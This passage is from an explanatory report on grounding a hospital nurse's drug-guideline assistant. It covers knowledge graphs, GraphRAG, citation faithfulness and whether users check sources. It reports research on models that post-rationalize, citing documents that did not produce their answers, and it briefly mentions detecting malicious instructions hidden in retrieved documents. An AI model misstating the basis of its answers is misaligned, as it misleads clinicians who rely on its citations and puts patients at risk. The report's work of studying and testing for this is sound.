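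Such checks miss errors like the nurse's 28 days because every part of the query fits the ontology. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of someone who asks who founded Dublin and gets a list of people born there. People can be born in cities, so the query passes. Looking for empty results helped even less, catching only 2.5% of the wrong answers. Nearly all the others came with plausible data. Two people examined a sample of the errors that every check had missed and agreed on the cause of 41. In 21 of these, the query took a wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it used a wrong filter or scope.

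A judge model that was also given the question caught 40.3% of wrong answers, with about as many false alarms as the ontology check. But when the researchers asked the models to reconsider the flagged answers, the models corrected 40 wrong answers and changed 83 right ones to wrong. A builder could use the judge's warnings to alert the nurse, but shouldn't have the assistant rewrite its answers automatically.

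How well a model writes queries depends heavily on the questions and the graph. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6% of the UniProt questions a program had generated from the graph's structure, but only 11.8% of 170 questions people had written. On a graph of chemical reactions, its accuracy fell by 27.8 percentage points when the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes. *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (2026) reports that a small model trained to write Cypher got 83% of queries right on one healthcare graph and 49% on Hetionet, a biomedical one. The hospital should use plain names in its graph and test the assistant on questions nurses have asked.

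A programmer and a pharmacist can also write a query in advance for each common kind of question, so that the model only has to choose one and fill in the drug and the event. The model could still choose the wrong event, but it couldn't invent a path through the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested a stricter version, in which ordinary code looked up the fact and chose the answer without a language model. That version answered every question correctly, though each question needed only one fact and the graph always contained it.

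### Whether the model already knew the fact

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tested four models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, on medical exam questions with and without access to PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases and genes. The graph changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points in either direction. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% without it and 92.0% with it. The models had probably learned most of these facts in training.

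The researchers then invented drugs and diseases, so that no model could know the answers. GPT-5.2 answered 21.3% of these multiple-choice questions correctly without the graph, about what guessing would give, and all of them with it. A hospital's own protocols are closer to these invented facts than to facts the model already knows. For facts it already knows, a graph can still give the nurse a source to check, even if it doesn't make the answer more accurate.

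But plain text worked just as well on invented facts. In a further test with 80 questions about 40 such facts, a model that received the relevant passage answered every question correctly. So did a system that extracted each fact from its passage, stored it in a graph with a record of its source, and looked it up there. The graph system called the model 40 times instead of 80 because it could reuse each fact. The researchers work for the company that makes the graph software, so their finding that text was equally accurate is more convincing.

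### Extracting a graph from documents

Few hospitals have a ready-made graph of their protocols. GraphRAG systems build one automatically, roughly like this:

1. A program splits the documents into passages.
2. A language model reads each passage and lists the entities and relations in it.
3. The program merges entities that appear in several passages, which connects facts from different documents.
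4. In some systems, the program also groups closely connected entities into communities, and a model writes a summary of each community.
5. When a question arrives, the program finds matching entities or summaries. It then gives the model the nearby facts, the original passages or the summaries to answer from.

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, compared several of these systems with ordinary vector search. All of them used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the answers. The first column of results is for Natural Questions, where most answers need only one fact, and scores how closely the answer's words match the correct one. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers on a set of questions that mostly need several documents:

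| What the system retrieves | Single facts | Inference | Comparison | Time | No answer in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, by vector search | 64.8 | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| Extracted facts only | 34.3 | 55.8 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 |
| Nearby facts and detailed summaries | 63.0 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| Broad summaries | 54.5 | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| Passages, found through a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 |

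Vector search did best on single facts, while most of the graph systems were much better at questions about time. Broad summaries worked best for comparisons, but when the documents held no answer, the system using them correctly said so in fewer than one case in five. A hospital needs an assistant that reliably declines such questions, so this weakness could outweigh the gain on comparisons.

Extracted facts alone did badly largely because the graph contained only about 66% of the entities that were correct answers. A better extraction model helps. When Han and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o for extraction, and used a larger model to write the answers, overall accuracy on the second set rose from 71.2% to 75.1%. Current models would probably extract more, but nothing in the graph shows that an entity is missing, so the hospital should compare a sample of its graph with the guidelines.

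Some of the early enthusiasm for GraphRAG came from tests in which a judge model picked the better of two summaries. Han and colleagues found that swapping the order of the summaries could reverse the judge's choice. GPT-5.4 showed less of this bias than GPT-4o but still had some.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on novels and American cancer guidelines in *When to use Graphs in RAG*. On questions that required combining facts from the novels, HippoRAG2 scored 53.4% and vector search with reranking scored 42.9%. On similar questions about the guidelines, the scores were closer, at 62.0% and 58.6%, perhaps because guidelines already group related facts under headings and leave less for a graph to connect. On simple questions about the guidelines, HippoRAG2 scored 66.3%, vector search 64.7% and Microsoft's GraphRAG 38.6%, so the choice of graph system mattered far more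 there than whether to use a graph.

Graph systems also take longer to set up than vector search. On the set of questions that need several documents, Han and colleagues prepared vector search in 135 seconds and two graph systems in 5,560 to 7,702 seconds. On a collection of long documents, HippoRAG2 used 220.6 million tokens in total, compared with 32.9 million for vector search.

These systems also make it harder to trace a claim to its source. A community summary may combine a national guideline, a local protocol and an old newsletter, and a nurse who sees only a citation to the summary can't tell which of them gave the interval. A system that answers from summaries should keep links to the underlying passages and check each claim against them.

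### A test with postoperative questions

Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, compared a graph, text retrieval and a combination of the two at the Mayo Clinic. The clinical team wrote 250 questions: 200 about recovery from surgery, 20 describing emergencies, and 30 on unrelated subjects that the system should refuse. All three systems used the same documents and the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and the majority decided whether each was correct:

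| Questions | Graph only | Text only | Graph and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 | 56.0% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| Recovery and emergencies | 50.9% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Emergencies alone | 65.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Unrelated subjects | 93.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |

The graph worked well when a few facts were enough, giving correct answers to nine of the ten questions about pain management. It gave correct answers to none of the ten about diet after surgery, which need a fuller explanation. The system declined to answer only 0.8% of all questions. A simple rule-based program built the graph with only eight kinds of entity and five kinds of relation, so a more carefully built graph would probably have done better.

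The combined system correctly answered five questions that text retrieval got wrong, and it missed none that text retrieval got right. Five is too few to rule out chance. Even if the improvement is real, it may not have come from the graph, because the combined system also ran a second search and substituted the text system's answer whenever its rules selected that answer, which happened for 44.8% of the questions. The combined system took 10.7 seconds on average to retrieve an answer, compared with 4.6 for text retrieval alone.

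Neither system was safe enough to advise patients unsupervised. Both failed to send a patient with a suspected blood clot for emergency care.

A knowledge graph can look more useful than it is when it is compared only with an unaided model. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* describes a system that gives a source with each answer and indicates when its evidence is insufficient. On 80 questions, adding the graph raised the mean accuracy score from 2.02 to 3.05. The comparison doesn't show whether retrieving the same information as text would have worked as well.

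### Lost conditions and the cost of upkeep

Extraction can remove the most important part of a rule. From the two sentences in section 4.2, a model might store only "drug A requires kidney function test within 14 days", which omits the dose increase and the exception for patients over 75. A query would return this fact with a genuine source, and even a carefully written query couldn't recover the omitted details. In Han and colleagues' test, adding the original text to the extracted facts raised the score on single-fact questions from 34.3 to 50.3.

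The hospital can prevent much of this by deciding which details each kind of fact must have. For a monitoring rule, these might be the event, the interval, the patients it covers, any exceptions, the date it took effect and the exact source sentence. The program should reject an entry with a blank field unless a pharmacist has marked that field as not applicable. The assistant should also show the source sentence in its paragraph, in case the source includes an unusual condition that the form has no field for.

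Somebody then has to keep the facts current. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* warns that maintaining a medical graph is costly and that the graph may lag behind clinical knowledge. When section 4.2 changes, the hospital must find every fact that came from it, which is easy only if each fact is stored with its source. The ontology needs upkeep as well. Orzechowski and colleagues found that the published ontology of Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, omitted four relations that each appeared at least 15,000 times in Rhea's data. A check based on that ontology would reject correct queries that used those relations.

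If each of the roughly 10,000 passages in Lewis, Thio and colleagues' NICE collection contained five facts, and a pharmacist needed two minutes to check each fact, the first review would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work. At the same rate, checking ten facts for each of the 200 drugs that nurses ask about most would take about 67 hours.

### When a graph is worth building

A graph is most useful for questions that have the same form and need exact values, such as questions about monitoring intervals, dose limits and interactions. It can also give complete lists. Suppose a pharmacist asks which drugs require a kidney test within a week of a dose increase. If there are 40 such drugs, a text search that returns ten passages will miss some, while a graph query returns every matching entry. The list is complete only if the graph is, but the hospital can check the graph in advance.

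An extracted graph may be worth trying when users often need to connect or count things across many documents. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) tested systems on 32 questions about several meetings. A GraphRAG system did far better than two alternatives on questions that required gathering information from different meetings. Its answers averaged 265 words, compared with 9 for HippoRAG, so users would have much more to check. The hospital could first try sending the graph only questions that span many documents. Han and colleagues had a model sort questions this way, which improved accuracy slightly. Running both systems and combining what they found improved accuracy more but required more computation.

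Text retrieval is the better starting point for most nurses' questions. It is easier to maintain, keeps the guideline's explanations and conditions, and did about as well as the best graph systems on ordinary medical questions. The hospital could begin with text, log the questions that nurses repeat, and add checked facts to the graph for those that need an exact value. If the graph has no entry for a question, the assistant can search the guidelines before declining to answer.

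## Testing whether the cited source produced the answer

The hospital knows where an interval came from when ordinary code reads it from a knowledge graph, but when a model writes the answer using retrieved passages, the interval may come from the cited guideline or from what the model memorized in training. The nurse would see the same words and citation either way. If the hospital revises the guideline, a model that relies on memory may keep giving the old interval.

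### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The system retrieved the document and gave it to the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

Citation recall and precision measure whether the cited documents support the answer, so they can't show whether those documents had any effect on it. A model might answer from memory and then look for a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

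Suppose a system retrieves one page that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first page and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model instead produces the answer from its training and cites the first page because that page matches the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the output is identical. A model that only searches for the word "Berlin" might cite the nightlife page, which doesn't support the answer.

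The output doesn't show whether the cited document caused the answer, so Wallat and colleagues propose testing for effects that this causal link should have. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer, unless the model reaches the same answer another way, such as from a different document. If adding an irrelevant document doesn't change the answer, the citations should also stay the same.

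### Pasting part of an answer into another document

The researchers tested how irrelevant documents affect Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave the model real search queries, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, pasted it into a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

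In one case, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage alongside its two original sources.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the study, give these counts:

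| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase appeared in the new answer | Altered document cited for it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The model evidently often cites a document because it contains the right words and is on roughly the right subject. This is a concern in a hospital, where most of the passages the assistant retrieves will be about the right drug.

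The 57% measures how often researchers could induce a bad citation by tampering with a document, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a share of the citations in current systems, and the study's own abstract does much the same. The percentages also leave out cases where the original phrase didn't reappear. With those cases included, the model cited the altered document in 39% of the cases with relevant but uncited documents. In the Carl Weathers example, the model kept its two original citations, which may have been faithful.

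The researchers also checked whether the altered documents could have produced the answers by themselves. For the 273 relevant but uncited documents that the model had cited after the change, they asked the question again with different documents:

- With only the altered document, the original phrase reappeared 57 times.
- With one document that the model had originally cited, it reappeared 100 times.
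- With all the originally cited documents, it reappeared 111 times.

So most of the altered documents were not enough to produce the answer, as the researchers had assumed. But the result also casts some doubt on whether the model was answering from memory. If it had been, it could have given the same answer whichever document it received, and it usually didn't. The counts aren't conclusive, because the model may have declined to answer or changed its wording. They are consistent with a model that uses its documents to answer but is unreliable about which ones it cites.

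### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They subtracted the rate at which the model would have cited the altered passage anyway:

effect of pasting = share citing the passage with the phrase − share citing it without the phrase

For passages the model had retrieved but not cited, the second share is zero. Removing the phrase restores the original input, and the program always picks the most probable next token, so the model repeats its original answer. Pasting in four words made the model cite the wrong passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, the question set Wallat and colleagues used. The figures were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

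The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time. But it cited the passage 100% of the time without the pasted words, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. When they counted only citations for the relevant claim, the effect was between 10.6% and 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues also describe counting only citations for the chosen phrase, so their 55% probably doesn't include citations for other claims.

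Part of the gap between 14% and 57% may come from the instructions. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so their model could cite the wrong source only by dropping the original one, while Command R+ could add a second citation. The models and the method of choosing phrases also differed, so neither figure is a general rate.

In both studies, a model might also have cited the altered passage because it was following instructions. For example, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a passage about the Joker in a Batman cartoon, the model cited that passage instead of the article on Ledger. The passage now contained words that partly answered the question, and the model had been instructed to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this explanation but didn't check by hand how often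 it applied.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model to search for information, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. Every model received the same passages, so the results don't show how the three would cite after running their own searches. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the pasted words.

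### What happens inside a model when it cites

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it adds a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question once with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a sentence of the same structure about something else.

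They then used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run into the other and measuring how the output changes. Here the output was the model's preference for "[", which begins a citation, over a full stop:

score = (preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation into the run with the irrelevant document raises the preference from −2 to 1, the score is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, which means the activation restores half of the difference.

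An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and later layers carried the result to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activation at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The question was the same in both runs, so the activation must have contained information about whether the name also appeared in the document. Many other components contributed. Corrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

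Van Dort and Heuss expected that if the model cited a document because it had used that document to answer, its activation at the answer, "Kampala", would affect the citation most. That activation was not among the most influential. They conclude that citing depends heavily on matching names and may run partly in parallel with answering.

The experiment was almost bound to find that names mattered most, though, because the irrelevant sentences had the same form as the relevant ones and a matching name was enough to tell them apart. A harder test would use a document that names Uganda but doesn't give its capital. The hospital's assistant faces this problem all the time, since nearly every passage in a guideline for drug A names drug A. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer itself, so they couldn't show that answering and citing use separate mechanisms.

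Strengthening the components the researchers had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, though that is a very small sample. When the researchers strengthened the same components on 6,808 questions that needed several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The model still failed almost every time, partly because it sometimes wrote "from Document 1" instead of using the required format. These components clearly affect how often the model cites, but adjusting them doesn't make it good at choosing sources.

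### Removing and altering documents

A hospital can test whether documents affect its assistant's answers without looking inside the model. The simplest test removes a document and measures the change:

effect of a document = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

*The Deterministic Horizon* applies this test to a regulatory compliance assistant. If the assistant cites paragraph 7 of a document for a decision, removing that paragraph should change the decision.

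Consider the nurse's 80-year-old patient and the hospital's two invented guideline sentences. The probability that the assistant writes "within one week" might be:

| Sentences supplied | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two-week rule and exception for over-75s | 0.90 |
| Exception only | 0.80 |
| Two-week rule only | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing the exception lowers the probability by 0.80, while removing the two-week rule lowers it by only 0.10. So the answer depends mainly on the exception, as it should.

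Removing one document at a time can miss a real influence. If the national guideline and the hospital's protocol both contain the exception, the assistant can use either, so removing just one may change nothing. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove random combinations of sentences and fit this equation to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

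Here p is the probability of the original statement, and each v is 1 if the program kept the corresponding sentence and 0 if the program removed it. Each weight w estimates how much its sentence contributed. In the example, w is about 4.4 for the exception and 0.8 for the two-week rule. If two documents contain the same exception, a quarter of the random combinations will leave out both, so both should receive some weight.

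The fitting method sets small weights to zero, which works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, the researchers needed 32 combinations for a text of 98 sentences. With 32 combinations, ContextCite matched or beat the simpler methods they compared it with, on two small models and three sets of tasks. The attention weights for each sentence were nearly as informative as ContextCite for one model but much less informative for the other.

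A sentence can strongly influence a statement without supporting it. If the assistant misreads the exception and writes "within ten days", the exception might still have the largest weight. ContextCite is therefore useful for finding out what went wrong. It can also help find malicious instructions that someone has hidden in a document to control the answer, which it ranked as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It can't recognise a false dose in a source, because a true dose would influence the answer just as much.

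Each combination requires another run of the model, so several teams have looked for shortcuts. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes first using a smaller model to rule out unimportant sources, which loses some accuracy. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns to use the model's attention to predict the effect of removing a source. If a vendor doesn't provide probabilities, the hospital can generate 20 answers with a document and 20 without it, then compare how often the claim appears.

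Altering a document can be more informative than removing it. Suppose the current rule is seven days. In a test copy of the corpus, the hospital changes it to nine and compares the answers:

| Documents supplied | If the model relies on them | If it relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 7 days | 7 days, if it learned the current rule |
| Rule changed to 9 days | 9 days | 7 days |
| Rule removed everywhere | Declines to answer | 7 days |

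An ordinary accuracy test uses only the current rule, so it can't show whether the assistant relied on the source or on memory. The altered rule should be plausible, because models are more likely to ignore absurd values. The hospital also needs enough test questions. If the assistant passes all 50 questions, it could still rely on memory for up to about 6% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

### Using signals from inside the model

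With access to a model's weights, a builder can trace individual words to documents. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a method called MIRAGE. It first finds the words in the answer that depend on the documents, by comparing the model's predictions for each word with and without them:

shift = Σ P(token with documents) × log[P(token with documents) ÷ P(token without documents)]

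Suppose the model has written "repeat the test within" and must choose between "one" and "two". Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with the documents, and 0.3 and 0.7 without them. The shift is 0.9 × log(3) + 0.1 × log(1/7), or about 0.79. For the next word, "week", the shift might be nearly zero, since grammar largely determines that word with or without the documents. For each word with a large shift, MIRAGE then uses gradients to estimate which words in the documents caused it.

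In one example, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad could prevent false alarms. According to the source it cited, the code would only stop the siren after someone had set it off. An entailment model wrongly classified the source as supporting the claim, but MIRAGE found no document that had influenced the sentence. In another answer to the same question, the model correctly wrote that a code can cancel the alarm, and MIRAGE traced this to the right document.

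On 1,144 questions and answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after tuning on 142 labelled examples. An entailment model reached 84.2% when the researchers translated everything into English. But the labels recorded only whether a document supported the answer, so these results don't show how well MIRAGE identifies the documents that influenced the model. Gradient methods can also give misleading results, and the researchers tested no language model with more than 7 billion parameters. For most hospitals, altering documents is easier and gives more direct evidence.

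### Tracing an answer to the training data

If the assistant keeps answering "seven days" after the hospital removes the rule, its builder might want to know where the model learned that answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all the training data of the open OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, for phrases that appear word for word in an answer. It keeps the longest and most unusual phrases and shows up to ten documents for each.

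The search is fast because OLMoTrace sorts the training data in advance. For the word "banana", it would list every ending ("a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana") in alphabetical order. A search for "nan" can then go straight to the right part of the list, as in a dictionary. OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to search for matches to an answer of around 450 tokens.

A match in OLMoTrace shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. OLMoTrace also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when variables were renamed in longer pieces of code, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first. It would probably have the same difficulty with a dosing rule that the model had reworded.

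Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Barez and colleagues give the basic formula:

influence = −(gradient for the answer) · H⁻¹ · (gradient for the training document)

The gradients measure how the model's error on each text changes with its weights. H describes how the gradient of the overall training error changes with the weights, and researchers use H⁻¹ to estimate how far the extra emphasis would move the weights. A negative result means the training document reduces the model's error on the answer, making that answer more likely. For a large model, H has too many entries to compute exactly, so researchers use approximations.

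*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes using such a method to search more than 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training data. Of the methods tested, it was the best at finding passages that influenced the model's answers, but a BM25 keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. The passages that influence an answer are therefore not always the ones a nurse would want to read, though the two became more similar as models and their training data grew.

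Most hospitals can't use either method, because the vendors of leading commercial models don't release their training data. Hospitals can still ask the assistant each test question without giving it any documents. If it answers correctly, it can answer from memory, so a correct answer with a good citation is weak evidence that it used the document.

### Does it matter if the source supports the claim?

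A nurse could reasonably object that she doesn't care how the assistant arrived at "within one week", as long as the current guideline says the same. People often remember a fact and then look up a reference for it.

Wallat and colleagues reply that medical and legal documents can be so complex that readers struggle to judge support. Readers may then trust an answer because its source has a good reputation, which is a poor reason if the source played no part in producing the answer. This is true, but a faithful citation wouldn't help such readers much. A model can use a document and misread it, so somebody still has to judge whether the document supports the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) argues more broadly that many applications require identifying both the sources that support an answer and those that caused it.

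Faithfulness matters more when documents change. Suppose the assistant answers 100 test questions about monitoring intervals correctly, with a supporting citation each time, but takes 15 of the answers from memory. It gets perfect scores for accuracy and support. If the hospital then revises all 100 intervals, up to 15 answers could be out of date the next day. Testing the assistant with altered documents would have revealed its reliance on memory before the revision.

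Post-rationalization might also make omissions more likely. If "two weeks" comes from the model's training and the model then searches the guideline for a matching sentence, it will find one and may omit the exception for patients over 75.

The hospital should therefore test for faithfulness before it introduces the assistant and whenever the vendor changes the model. It doesn't need to show nurses how much each document influenced each answer. The test should include local rules that differ from national guidance as well as recently changed rules, because the model's memory is likely to be wrong about both.

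## Whether people check the sources

A link to the right guideline protects the patient only if the nurse opens it and notices that the answer is wrong. The FDA expects clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but many people who can check a source don't. Ordinary web users rarely open the links they are given. Doctors who had to look at the sources made better decisions overall, but they often accepted a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it.

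### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

Researchers long hoped that explaining a program's advice would help people decide when to follow it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies to see whether a person and a program together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the answer. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it did so even without the explanation, when people saw only the program's advice and its confidence. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the studies had published their results, so the pattern may be less clear than it looks.

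"In Search of Verifiability" concludes that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If a program reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check the path in seconds, though finding it might have taken minutes. But if a program calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the whole review to learn that the critic thought the film was terrible.

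Easy verification can make even a poor program useful. In one of the paper's examples, a program is right 10% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If she can always tell when the program is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.82

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider being able to check the answer more important than having an explanation that describes how the program reached it. They name factual questions with a highlighted passage from a trusted source as a rare case where such checking works, which supports using source links in narrow applications.

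The maze also shows the limits of a link. A valid path proves that there is a way out, but if a path is blocked, there may still be another. To tell which of three exits is nearest, a person needs to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a quoted rule can't show that the guideline has no exceptions to it, so the nurse still needs the surrounding section.

### What ordinary users do with sources

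Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and others saw five. The citations were either search results for the answer or random links from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust further. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

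Each citation appeared as a number, and users could see its web address by holding the mouse over it. Ding and colleagues counted this as a check, and people checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing the address may therefore be enough for people to notice an irrelevant source, although those who looked may already have been suspicious. They can't tell from the address whether a relevant page supports the claim.

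People check even less during everyday searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Many of these searches probably didn't matter enough to check, and the 1% figure covers only the first three links in each summary.

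People describe themselves as more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common method was searching elsewhere. Some people may instead ask the chatbot where it got a claim, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that this can lead them back to the system that made the claim.

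Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't make them open many sources either. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on sources most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots.

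To find out whether sources improve decisions, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions each, with an answer from a model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with links to three web pages, and some with both or neither:

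| What came with the answer | People were right when the model was right | People were right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Supporting detail | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Supporting detail and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Supporting detail made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, but when the model was wrong, adding supporting detail removed most of their benefit. The figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot.

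Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. People spent about twice as long on a question when they opened links, 2.11 minutes instead of 1.08. They chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be due to more careful people clicking more. Those who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

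### Professionals with a duty to check

The nurse has more reason to check than someone answering trivia questions, and she is trained to read a guideline. The closest test of someone in her position is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 doctors who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an assistant's answer with its sources, had to judge whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

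Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. What they did when they disagreed with the assistant depended heavily on whether they thought any source supported it:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the assistant | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, doctor wrong: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
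| Assistant wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors almost always resisted a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it. When a source did seem to support it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the doctors couldn't reliably tell a source that proved an answer from one that merely discussed the right disease or drug. They suggest that the second kind may be more dangerous than no source.

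The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. The doctors rated the sources after seeing the assistant's answer, so someone already persuaded by it might have been more willing to call a source supportive. No group simply reconsidered its answers, so some of the overall improvement may have come from a second look. The researchers also hid the sources' titles, whereas the nurse could use a title or date to recognise an outdated guideline.

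Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, which is a high share, but the results show that a hospital can't rely on seniority alone.

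Lawyers have a duty to check their citations, and a case that doesn't exist should be easy to detect. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) nevertheless reports more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number is growing every year despite court sanctions. Some of these filings came from people representing themselves. The count isn't a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI citations that someone did check. Real cases that don't support the claim are harder to spot. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool cited a case that didn't support its answer.

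People may check sources more after they come across a fabricated citation. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But people who check more also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show which came first.

### How many errors get through

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Its users check 20% of the answers, chosen at random, and catch 80% of the errors in those they check. The number of errors that get through is:

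wrong answers × (1 − share checked × share caught) = 100 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 84

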